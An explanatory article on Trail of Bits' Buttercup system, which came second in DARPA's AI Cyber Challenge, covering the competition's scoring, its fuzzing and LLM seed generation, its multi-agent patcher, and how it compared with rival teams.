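# Buttercup: Trail of Bits' system for finding and patching software vulnerabilities

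## The competition and the idea behind Buttercup

Buttercup is a computer program that finds and repairs security vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java code without human help. Such programs are usually called cyber reasoning systems (CRSs). Trail of Bits, a security research firm in New York, built Buttercup for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Seven CRSs reached the final. On 8 August 2025, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, DARPA announced that Buttercup had come second, winning Trail of Bits $3 million. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19.

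Buttercup combines fuzzing with large language models (LLMs). Fuzzing, the older technique, runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. An LLM is a model trained on text and code that writes text or code in reply to a prompt. Buttercup's designers had to decide which jobs to give to each technique.

### One bug, from crash to repair

The final included shadowsocks-libev, a small proxy program of about 19,000 lines of C. The organisers had planted five memory errors in a function that reads JSON, a common text format for settings and data. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole competition, classifies all five as heap buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory it has reserved. An attacker who controls the input can sometimes use such an error to crash the program or take it over.

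Finding the error by fuzzing requires a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test (here, the JSON function). The fuzzer also needs a seed, a starting input to mutate, such as a short, valid JSON file. It changes a character, repeats a string or drops a bracket, then runs the harness on the result. When a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus, its stored collection of useful inputs, and mutates it further. Eventually, one of these inputs may push the parser past the end of its memory block.

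The program might well keep running with damaged memory and show no sign of trouble. Fuzzing builds therefore include a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop the program when a given kind of error occurs and report what happened and on which line. An input that reliably triggers the vulnerability is called a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

To repair the flaw, Buttercup looks up the faulty function in its program model, a searchable index of the project's functions and types, and passes the code to the patcher, where several LLM agents write and test a fix. For these overflows the fix is a boundary check, a few lines that compare the position in the block with the block's size before each access. The patcher rebuilds the program, runs the PoV again to check whether the program still crashes, and runs the project's own tests to check whether anything else has broken.

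The competition also used SARIF reports, which are warnings in a standard format from static-analysis tools (tools that examine code without running it). Such a tool might flag the same line of the JSON function, and competitors had to judge whether the warning was valid. A bundle is a submission that links the PoV, patch or SARIF judgement for one vulnerability, so that a maintainer doesn't have to match them up. Matching can be hard. For example, the five shadowsocks overflows differ only by line number, and CRSs that grouped crashes by function wrongly treated them as a single bug.

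### The final

Most of the detailed evidence about the final comes from a study that Zhang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They had the organisers' database of challenges, results and logs, the source code of all seven CRSs, and the teams' answers to a questionnaire. Nine of the 21 authors had also signed Team Atlanta's report on its own winning system, five more belonged to two other competing teams, and six worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition. Team Atlanta also helped fund the research. Nobody from Trail of Bits is an author, although Michael Brown, who led the Buttercup team, took part in discussions and gave feedback. These ties give little reason to doubt the scores and counts, which come from the official database, but there is reason to take a little more care with the study's explanations of why one system beat another.

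The final lasted about 143 hours. Teams lost access to their cloud machines when it opened, and from then on each CRS received challenges, worked on them and submitted its results alone. There were 48 scored challenges from 24 real projects, the smallest with 16,000 lines of code and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, on the model of past bugs, so that the LLMs could not simply recall them from training data. (Slightly different totals are in circulation: Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, counted 53 challenges, which includes five unscored ones without harnesses, and 70 known vulnerabilities.)

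Sixteen of the challenges were full scans, in which a vulnerability could lie anywhere in the repository that a harness could reach. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the CRS received a code base and a proposed change to it, and only vulnerabilities that the change introduced or exposed counted. An old flaw in inactive code would count if the change activated that code. A CRS had 12 hours for a full scan and 6 for a delta scan, with up to eight challenges open at once. Real flaws that nobody had planted could also earn points. The organisers also sent 13 SARIF reports, of which eight were valid.

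### How the points worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the scoring formulas. A PoV had a base value of 2 points, a patch 6, and a correct SARIF judgement 1. These values fell linearly to half by the deadline, starting from the beginning of the challenge for PoVs and patches, and from the report's arrival for SARIF judgements.

A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earned a bonus of half their combined value. A correct link to a SARIF report added up to 3 more points, so a bundle was worth at most 7. A wrong link made the bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but DARPA's formula, read literally, sets the SARIF bonus to zero in a wrong bundle, so the minimum would be −4.

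These weights strongly favoured systems that also patched the vulnerabilities they found. An immediate PoV earned 2 points on its own and 12 with a working patch and a bundle linking the two. To count as working, a patch had to stop every crash from every PoV that any team or the organisers had produced for that vulnerability, and pass the project's functional tests. Trail of Bits concluded in *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that a patch had to remove the root cause, not merely filter out one particular crashing input.

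Finally, an accuracy multiplier scaled the total for each challenge. Let r be the share of a CRS's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The multiplier is then

1 − (1 − r)⁴

At 50% accuracy this comes to 0.9375, a loss of about 6%, and at 40% it comes to 0.87, a loss of 13%. Zhang and colleagues report both of these losses. At 90% accuracy the loss is 0.01%.

Suppose a CRS is working on a 12-hour full scan. It submits a PoV after 3 hours, when the time factor is 0.875, and earns 1.75 points. A patch at the halfway mark earns 4.5 points. Bundling the two adds half of their combined 6.25 points, so the total is 9.375 from three accurate submissions. If the CRS had also submitted three patches that fixed nothing, r would be 3/6 and the score would drop only slightly, to 8.79. With seven useless patches, r would be 0.3, the multiplier would be 0.76, and the score would drop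 by about a quarter, to 7.12.

A duplicate PoV did not count against a team as long as it reproduced a crash, but a redundant patch for a vulnerability that the CRS had already fixed counted as inaccurate. A team could therefore score higher if its CRS recognized when two crashes had the same cause.

### The road to the final

Trail of Bits had entered DARPA's earlier contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, where its system ranked second by number of verified bugs. In March 2024 the company became one of seven small companies to receive $1 million each to build a CRS for AIxCC. The central principle Trail of Bits (2024) set out in the announcement was that AI should complement conventional analysis, not replace it.

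The firm had some evidence for this from VulChecker, a machine-learning tool it had built with researchers at Georgia Tech to look for vulnerabilities in source code. VulChecker beat a commercial analyser on integer overflows, which fixed rules tend to miss, but did no better on stack buffer overflows, which rules catch well and usually with fewer resources. The firm also worried about errors compounding across steps. If each step in a four-step chain is right 80% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 41% of the time.

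The semifinal followed in August 2024, with challenges from five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server nginx. Each CRS had four hours and $100 of LLM queries per challenge (Trail of Bits, 2024). Together, the competing systems found 22 of the 59 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15, by Carney's count. According to Trail of Bits (2024), Buttercup was the first to patch six bugs and the first to discover three. It advanced as one of seven finalists from a field of 42. Each finalist received $2 million to prepare for the next round. Trail of Bits used the money to rebuild Buttercup almost from scratch, but kept the high-level design.

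### The design rule

That design came from Michael Brown, the lead designer, and Ian Smith, his co-designer. In OpenSSF's interview *Buttercup’s Hybrid Approach* (2026), Brown said that they listed the five or six things a CRS had to do really well and asked how best to solve each one. The rest was the engineering work of chaining the answers together. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the slides of the team's DEF CON talk, reduces the list to four tasks: discovering and proving vulnerabilities, gathering the code that gives them context, creating and validating patches, and coordinating this work to use resources well and maximise the score.

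For each task, the team chose between conventional analysis and an LLM. Brown thought LLMs were poor at looking at code and producing an input that crashes it, or even one that reaches a particular point in the program. Fuzzers do this well but slowly, so Buttercup leaves most of the search to them and uses an LLM to write better seeds. It also uses LLMs to write patches, because no good conventional tool exists for that. Whenever Buttercup uses an LLM, it sets a small problem, supplies plenty of context and checks the output with tools before passing it to the next stage. Zhang and colleagues add that the team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models would be good enough if the problem was broken down well.

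The jobs assigned to LLMs changed over time. In March 2024 the firm planned not to use LLMs to identify new vulnerabilities in source code, because it thought they reasoned too badly. By the final, one component of Buttercup used an LLM to look for such vulnerabilities and write PoVs for those it found. The firm had changed its mind about LLMs but still followed its rule of using whichever technique does a given job better. Brown has said that the models were much better than he expected, especially at patching.

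Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, was less inclined to choose among techniques. Its system, described in *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025), ran several fuzzing engines side by side and let them share seeds, since each does well on different programs. The team also included several independent bug-finding modules and eight patching agents, reasoning that any technique that could contribute something unique was worth including.

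Theori, a security company in Texas, built its system mainly around LLMs. Its engineers wrote in *Building Effective LLM Agents* that they used agents to detect vulnerabilities, produce PoVs, write patches and analyse crashes. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams, says that a static analyser in Theori's system produced thousands of suspected bugs and LLM agents then reasoned about which were real.

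### The result

The table gives the final ranking, with the points by category as Zhang and colleagues report them.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Total | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
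| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | – |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | – |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | – |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | – |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to how reliably the systems kept running. They note that a low score may reflect an outage as easily as a weak technique, and they warn against reading the ranking, with the ensemble first and the agents third, as a judgment of the three designs.

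Buttercup came second without being an exceptional bug finder. 42-b3yond-6ug scored a third more for PoVs but finished sixth, because a fault in its submission code lost it most of its patch points. Buttercup scored slightly lower than Theori on PoVs and patches, and clearly lower on SARIF reports. Its 15-point lead on bundles more than made up the difference, although Theori would have finished ahead without the accuracy multiplier.

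## How Buttercup finds vulnerabilities with fuzzers and language models

Buttercup earned its 52.4 PoV points with two off-the-shelf fuzzers and a component that uses LLMs to write inputs for them. Several rival teams modified their fuzzers or added new ones, while Trail of Bits focused on improving the seed inputs for the standard ones.

### From repository to shared corpus

Buttercup starts with a repository in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Each project in this format includes one or more harnesses and a script that builds it with sanitizers, so Buttercup doesn't have to work out how to compile unfamiliar code. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,000 such projects. Trail of Bits' guide to the code, *Buttercup Cyber Reasoning System (CRS)*, lists existing harnesses as a requirement, so Buttercup can't search code that no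 harness reaches.

Buttercup then builds the program with and without various sanitizers, according to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!*, and starts fuzzing. Many identical workers, called fuzzer bots, each pick from the active harnesses and run a short fuzzing campaign, using libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. Memory errors are rare in Java, so Jazzer's sanitizers mostly check for other dangerous behaviour, such as opening a file outside the permitted directory or passing an attacker's text to a database as a command.

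The short campaigns make sense given the number of harnesses. The 24 projects in the final had 301 in total, ranging from one in several projects to 55 in the network library nDPI, and Buttercup had no way to predict which would lead to a vulnerability. Sampling gives every harness some fuzzing time, but a promising harness gets only a share of the machines.

Each fuzzing bot runs only briefly. To preserve its progress, merger bots copy the inputs it finds from its local corpus into a shared one, where the next bot to pick that harness can continue. The LLM component adds its inputs to the same corpus. When an input triggers a sanitizer, a crash or a timeout, Buttercup records it as a PoV, and a later stage groups the PoVs by underlying bug.

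### The program model

To write a useful input, an LLM needs to see the code that will process it, but a project the size of Wireshark is far too big to fit in a prompt. Even when the code would fit, Brown thinks it's better to leave most of it out. He argued in Unsupervised Learning's *A Conversation with Michael Brown About Designing AI Systems* (2025) that every extra word in a prompt dilutes the model's attention, so a thousand relevant tokens (word fragments) will usually give better results than a million.

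Buttercup builds its program model with two conventional tools. Tree-sitter parses the source files and finds where each function and type begins and ends. CodeQuery builds an index for looking up names across the whole project. An LLM can query the program model through LangGraph, a programming library that lets LLMs call outside tools. The LLM requests a particular function, and Buttercup looks it up and adds its source code to the next prompt.

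In the shadowsocks example, the model might start from the harness, which calls the function json_parse_ex, then retrieve the code for that function and for the type that holds the parsed values. After a few such requests, it has retrieved perhaps several hundred of the 19,000 lines of code.

### Three tasks for the language model

The LLM component, seed-gen, has three tasks. Trail of Bits describes the first two as support for the fuzzers and the third as an independent search for bugs. In all three, the model collects context from the code before it writes anything.

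The first task produces the initial seeds for a harness. The model reads the harness to determine its input format, such as a few bytes of settings followed by a PDF file, and writes sample inputs in that format. This task mattered more to Buttercup than to most of its rivals because Buttercup started the final with no seeds collected in advance, whereas five of the other six teams had gathered them from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub.

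In the second task, the model reads a function that the fuzzers have covered poorly and tries to write inputs that reach it. A fuzzer may get stuck at a check that random changes almost never satisfy, such as a particular keyword followed by a correct length. Zhang and colleagues, who had at least two security experts review each team's code, describe Buttercup's targets as "frontier" functions, meaning those at the edge of the code already covered.

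In the third task, the model has to find a vulnerability and write a PoV for it. The model explores the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, writes an input to test it, and tries again if nothing happens. Trail of Bits calls this the most expensive of the three tasks. The model receives guidance on types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue maintained by the research organisation MITRE. In a delta scan, it also receives the proposed code change.

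Five other finalists first listed suspected bugs, and most of them then had agents investigate the most likely ones. Buttercup made no such list and let its agent decide what to pursue as it worked. Brown had some reason to distrust such lists. He told Unsupervised Learning that a colleague had asked an LLM several hundred times where the vulnerability was in code that had been formally proved correct. The model invented one every time. When asked instead whether the code had a vulnerability at all, it was still wrong quite often. Trail of Bits has not published this experiment, but it would explain why the firm preferred to check suspected bugs by running the program. No input can crash a program through a vulnerability that doesn't exist, so a model's mistake wastes money but does not lead to a false report.

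The agent also had less information than some of its rivals. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish gave their PoV-writing agents access to a debugger and coverage data, which shows which lines an input has reached. Buttercup's agent had neither. If its input failed to crash the program, the agent could not easily tell whether the program had rejected the input at the first format check or had run the suspect line without harm, two failures that call for different corrections.

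### Why the model writes Python

In each of these tasks, the model writes a Python script that generates the input, rather than the input itself. Four other finalists did the same.

LLMs produce text, while many programs read binary formats containing bytes that have no textual form, so it helps to have the model write a script that generates the inputs. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Seed Generation in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) describes an earlier system, SeedMind, that had the model write a generator instead of the seeds themselves. A script can also do calculations that a model would get wrong. Team Atlanta's *MLLA* gives the example of a web request that must carry the SHA-256 hash of a certain phrase, a 32-byte value that looks random. An LLM is very unlikely to work out the hash token by token, but it can easily write the line of Python that computes it. A script can also produce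 a string of 10,000 characters with one line of code, or generate many variations on one input.

The language model contributes knowledge of how formats and attacks work. Trail of Bits mentions SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, and path traversal, in which a file name points to a location outside the intended directory. A fuzzer that changes characters at random is very unlikely to produce a meaningful SQL command, whereas an LLM has been trained on thousands of them.

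Failed attempts can still be useful. Suppose the model suspects that a network program mishandles long records of a certain type. Its script builds a well-formed message with a 64-byte record, but the memory block holds 100 bytes, so nothing overflows. The message still passes the format checks and reaches the suspect code. If no earlier input had done so, the message joins the corpus, and the fuzzers start changing it. Fuzzers often lengthen fields, so one of them may well cause the overflow.

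This kind of help went mainly in one direction. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish also passed fuzzer results back to the agents that wrote PoVs, but Buttercup did not.

### What it found

In the final, 28 of the 31 PoVs that counted towards Buttercup's accuracy were correct (90.3%). Trail of Bits says that Buttercup's PoVs covered 20 of the 25 weakness classes that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Zhang and colleagues counted 34 classes among the planted vulnerabilities, so 25 is not quite the right total to compare with. On one task Buttercup scored within five minutes. Every finalist, including Buttercup, found at least one vulnerability that nobody had planted, and together they found 25 in 10 projects.

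The table shows how the PoV points divide between the two languages.

| Team | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Shellphish | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Buttercup came fourth in both C and Java. The two leaders in C had put a lot of work into their fuzzers, while the two leaders in Java relied most heavily on LLMs. These results may show which technique suits each language, but outages distort the figures. Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from the Java project poi, which held seven of the 23 planted Java vulnerabilities. Buttercup scored little after the third of the final's seven phases, and the later phases contained many C bugs that were easy to find.

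After the semifinal, the team concluded that Buttercup needed better testing and handling of Java challenges. It also thought that seeds tailored to specific weakness classes might have helped. In the final, Java accounted for 41% of Buttercup's PoV points, slightly more than its 37% share of the planted vulnerabilities. The outage probably inflated the 41% figure, but Java no longer looks like a particular weakness.

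One of Buttercup's finds had little to do with LLMs. The organisers had planted a signed integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, meaning that a calculation could give a result too large for the variable that holds it. AddressSanitizer, the usual sanitizer for C, checks how a program uses memory but not its arithmetic, so a fuzzer running only a build with AddressSanitizer could generate the right input and still miss the bug. Detecting it requires UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which reports operations whose result the C language leaves undefined. Several teams had included this sanitizer, but Zhang and colleagues found that only Buttercup handled the vulnerability correctly. Ordinary fuzzing was enough to trigger the bug, but a system also had to run the right build and recognise the report as a vulnerability.

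### Are LLMs poor at producing crashing inputs?

Buttercup divides work between fuzzers and language models according to Brown's view of the models' limits. In the Unsupervised Learning interview, he said that models read source code much as they read ordinary language, which gives them little information about what a machine will do when it runs the compiled program. In the OpenSSF interview, he described the LLM as an accelerator that helps the fuzzers cover a harness sooner and steers them towards vulnerabilities rather than harmless bugs.

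Zhang and colleagues ran parallel fuzzing, without any LLM, on the harnesses that led to the planted vulnerabilities. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated the experiment three times, and counted a vulnerability as found if any run found it. Fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall.

The C result supports Brown's faith in fuzzers, although the organisers had deliberately made many of the C bugs easy to find in order to test patching. Fuzzing was harder in Java because the programs often require highly structured input such as XML, the default seeds are worse, and many of the planted bugs make a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

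Plain fuzzing missed 29 vulnerabilities. Six of the seven CRSs, including Buttercup, each found between 7 and 16 of these, and together they found 22. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the code change gives a strong hint about where to look. Some required a correctly structured spreadsheet or PDF. Others required input that was compressed, URL-encoded or matched a particular pattern.

Zhang and colleagues credit LLMs with most of this. Directed fuzzing, a conventional way to use a hint about a bug's location, steers the fuzzer towards chosen functions, but *SeedSmith* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it often fails to trigger a crash even after a long campaign. In the final, the two teams that used directed fuzzing found no delta-scan bugs that the others had missed. Buttercup had added little to ordinary fuzzing except LLMs, so they probably explain its extra finds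 too.

This result is evidence against the second half of Brown's claim, that LLMs do poorly even at getting an input to a particular point in a program. Brown has said that LLM-written seeds worked much better than he expected. But the result doesn't show how often an LLM wrote the crashing input itself and how often a fuzzer produced it from an LLM's seed. Only crashing inputs written by an LLM would count against his view that LLMs are poor at crashing programs.

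Another team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, provides better evidence on that point. It got about 90% of its PoVs directly from LLMs, according to Trail of Bits' summary of an interview given before the results came out, and it scored almost exactly as many PoV points as Buttercup. It did so by running thousands of agents at once and letting them revise their attempts, so Brown may still be right that just showing a model some code and asking for a crash works badly. But as a general statement about LLMs, his claim was already too strong in 2025. It looks weaker now, as Zhang and colleagues point to striking bug-finding results from newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

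In the final, every team missed two vulnerabilities planted in curl, a program for transferring data, that could be reached only through several steps of encryption or scrambling. A Python script can carry out each step perfectly, but the LLM must still work out the whole sequence from the code, and one mistake makes the input fail.

It remains unknown how much each part of Buttercup contributed. Measuring this would require running the system repeatedly with one component switched off at a time, which Zhang and colleagues considered too expensive for their study. Chin and colleagues point out that the competition scored only whole systems, so its data can't be used to credit individual techniques either. Their framework, OSS-CRS, runs components from different CRSs under the same limits on computing and LLM spending. Its registry, hosted by OpenSSF, now lists Buttercup's seed generator as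 a separate module, which should make the experiment easier.

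## How Buttercup writes, checks and submits patches

Patches and the bundles that depended on them earned Buttercup 166 of its 219 points. Brown told OpenSSF that the patcher was the project's most important part and its biggest success. The patcher is fairly small, at under 6,000 lines of Python according to Trail of Bits' conference slides.

### From a crash to a patch

The patcher starts when Buttercup has a PoV that doesn't look like a duplicate. An LLM agent first looks for the root cause, and can use up to 15 PoVs if Buttercup has several for the same bug. It reads the sanitizer's report, which includes a stack trace listing the chain of function calls that led to the error. It then retrieves the relevant code through the program model and writes an explanation. For one of the shadowsocks overflows, it would retrieve json_parse_ex and any related code, and might conclude that the parser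 writes to the next position in a memory block without checking that the block is long enough.

A second agent chooses how to fix the problem. For the parser, a boundary check is a better choice than reserving a larger block, because a longer input would overflow that block too.

A third agent writes the code. It receives snippets of the existing program, each with a name, a file path and line numbers, and returns the old and new code for each snippet it changes. An ordinary patch file needs exact line numbers and line counts, which an LLM can easily get wrong. Buttercup's format omits both, so conventional code can apply the change by searching the file for the old text and replacing it with the new.

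Buttercup then builds the patched program and runs the PoVs and the project's own tests on it. If any step fails, a reflection agent analyses the failure and advises on the next attempt. A compiler error may mean only that a declaration is missing, but if a PoV still crashes the program, the diagnosis may be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found that four other finalists gave their patching agents a debugger or coverage data, and three showed them the bytes of the PoV. Buttercup's agents had none of these and relied on the crash report and the source code.

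### Why code directs the agents

Sources differ on how many agents the patcher has. The best figure for the system that competed is four, which Zhang and colleagues counted in the code submitted for the final. These agents handle root-cause analysis, strategy, patch creation and reflection. The slides describe three roles (a software engineer, a security engineer and a quality engineer), which probably group the same work into broader categories. The release post from Trail of Bits gives the number as seven but doesn't list them, and may count smaller steps separately.

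Conventional code mostly decides which agent acts next. Trail of Bits chose this over a supervising LLM that reads each result and picks the next agent because it wanted more control over the process. The normal order needs no judgement, since a patch has to exist before Buttercup can build it, and every choice left to an LLM is another opportunity for error. After a failure, the right next step depends on what went wrong, so Buttercup uses an LLM to choose it.

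According to Brown, when the team began, its members were still using GPT-3.5 through a chat window, and systems of several cooperating agents were almost unheard of. The team took the idea for such a system from a few early papers. By the final, the patcher's preferred model was GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering. However, only about $600 of Buttercup's $21,100 LLM bill went to OpenAI and nearly all the rest went to Anthropic, so either patching was very cheap or Anthropic's Claude models did much of it.

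### Checks before submission

Buttercup tests each patch against up to 15 PoVs per sanitizer, because a patch that blocks only one particular input would pass a test that used only that input. Team Atlanta's system used a single PoV while writing a patch and more just before submission. Buttercup used the larger set throughout, which takes longer but exposes a weak patch while the agents can still improve it. Using more PoVs also gave some indication of how a patch would do in the official scoring, which included crashing inputs from the other teams.

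Buttercup also never submitted a patch without a PoV. The final's rules allowed such patches, and Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse all tried patching suspected bugs that they couldn't trigger. A successful patch could earn up to 6 points. But without a crashing input, a CRS can check only that the program still builds and passes its existing tests, so these teams limited the number of such patches and delayed submitting them, in Theori's case by at least 45 minutes.

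Buttercup could have checked its patches more thoroughly. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for remaining crashes, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues caution that Shellphish may also have patched easier bugs.

### Grouping crashes by cause

Fuzzers can produce hundreds of crashes from one flaw. Buttercup first discards PoVs whose stack traces it has already seen, then groups those with similar traces. Later it also groups PoVs that the same patch stops.

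The second method catches duplicates that comparing stack traces would miss. Suppose one function miscalculates a length and two others rely on the result. The program can then crash in either of those two functions, and the stack trace will differ depending on which one. A patch that corrects the calculation stops both crashes, so Buttercup treats them as one vulnerability.

Whenever a new PoV arrives, Buttercup works out the smallest set of patches that covers all the PoVs it has. Team Atlanta's system considered only PoVs that no existing patch stopped. Recalculating the whole set can produce a better one, but Buttercup risks submitting a second patch for a vulnerability it has already fixed. Revising bundles didn't carry this risk, because teams could change them freely until the deadline without losing points for lateness. Buttercup rebuilt its bundles as the groups changed.

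Both methods could fail on the five shadowsocks overflows. Because only their line numbers differ, a comparison that tolerates small differences is likely to merge them, and matching by similarity did fail on them in the final. Grouping by patch can fail too, because some CRSs noticed the repeated mistake and wrote one good patch that fixed all five overflows. A program that groups crashes by patch would then wrongly attribute them to a single cause. Buttercup may never have really faced this problem, because shadowsocks came up in the third phase or later, around when Buttercup largely stopped scoring.

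Buttercup handled SARIF reports with the same caution. It called a report valid if one of its PoVs matched the location in the warning, and otherwise gave no answer, so it could not earn points on the five invalid reports. It judged only one of the 13 reports, and got it right. Team Atlanta followed the same rule and judged eight, but twice matched a PoV to an invalid report. 42-b3yond-6ug asked an LLM to assess every report, got 10 of the 13 right and scored 9.7 points to Buttercup's 1.0. That 8.7-point gap equals Buttercup's final lead over Theori, so the cautious rule could have hurt Buttercup's ranking, although the outage also reduced the number of PoVs it could match.

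### How accurate it was

The table shows how many of each team's counted submissions were correct, based on the rates Zhang and colleagues report, and how many points each team lost to the accuracy multiplier.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Bundles | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | 35 of 36 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | 19 of 19 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | 17 of 19 | 16.3 |
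| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | 8 of 13 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | 7 of 7 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1.1 |

Buttercup's accuracy was 90.3% for PoVs and 79.2% for patches. Trail of Bits often describes the system as 90% accurate, which matches only the PoV rate. The firm's product page, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup*, correctly applies the figure to reproducing and proving bugs. The firm's results post is easier to misread because it gives the 90% figure in a heading, followed by a paragraph about correct patches and bundles.

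Trail of Bits says in the same post that Buttercup submitted the competition's largest patch, at over 300 lines, and also scored with a patch that changed one line. The firm presents the large patch as a sign that Buttercup understands complex code, but doesn't say whether that patch scored. Size is also a doubtful measure, since a maintainer has to review every line and many of the planted bugs could be fixed by adding a small check.

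### Did accuracy decide second place?

Before seeing the full data, Trail of Bits said it believed its accurate patches and bundles had been a determining factor in its second place. The scores support this, at least against Theori. If neither team had lost points to the multiplier, Theori would have finished ahead of Buttercup, 227.0 to 220.0.

Buttercup's entire lead over Theori came from bundles (65.1 points to 49.8), but bundle scores also depended on accuracy. Each team submitted 19 bundles, and two of Theori's were wrong. Seven of the eight wrong bundles in the final were wrong because a patch didn't work. The multiplier also reduced Theori's bundle points, along with the rest of its score.

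Theori got 20 of its 63 submitted patches right, compared with 19 of 24 for Buttercup. But the multiplier reduced Theori's score by only about 7%, which changed the ranking only because the two teams were so close. Without a multiplier in the rules, Buttercup's designers might also have submitted more patches. Fourth-placed All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain would have stayed more than 50 points behind Buttercup even without its penalty.

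### How a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language. Its compiler is supposed to pack the arguments of a function call into an array when there are 15 or more. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes didn't pack them when there were exactly 15. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

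The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array. The PoV no longer crashed the program, so the patch passed. But other functions that read arguments had no such check and could still crash. And if the first argument was an array, it passed the new check and the program silently used the wrong arguments.

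Tests miss mistakes like this because a PoV triggers the flaw in only one way, and a project's tests may never run the code that the patch changes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a fix that stops the PoV but breaks part of a feature is worse than no fix, because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability.

To see how common the problem is, Zhang and colleagues gave the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities to two simpler patching agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent) and MultiRetrieval (a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system). Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model available during the competition. Experts reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic test and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%). One rejected patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced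 the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with Buttercup's 21% error rate and conclude that the more accurate finalists made considerably fewer such mistakes. The comparison probably favors Buttercup. Its 19 correct patches had passed the competition's automatic scoring, which used many hidden PoVs, but an expert might have rejected some of the patches. The two agents had to attempt every vulnerability, including many that Buttercup never reached.

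### Why patching went better than expected

Brown had expected a much lower success rate, and he credits the better result to the small tasks and tool checks in Buttercup's design. In the OpenSSF interview, he compared LLMs to junior developers, who will probably make a mess of a whole application but can often fix a single bug. He added that the problem was somewhat easier because the targets were open-source projects, whose code the models had already seen in training.

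Most of the planted bugs were new, so the models had probably been trained on the surrounding code but not on the fixes. Models have a bigger advantage on public vulnerabilities because their training data may include the fixes. On an existing set of 300 public vulnerabilities, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the patches from three recent coding agents closely resembled the developers' own, which suggests that the models were partly reproducing fixes from their training data.

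### Newer models

Patching has improved since the final. In February 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* tested ten combinations of coding agent and model on the same 63 vulnerabilities. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. Reviewers still rejected 20% to 40% of the patches that passed the tests, most often because a patch changed the program's normal behaviour. Collecting patches from several agents and asking an LLM to choose the best one usually beat any single agent, but going beyond three candidates brought little benefit.

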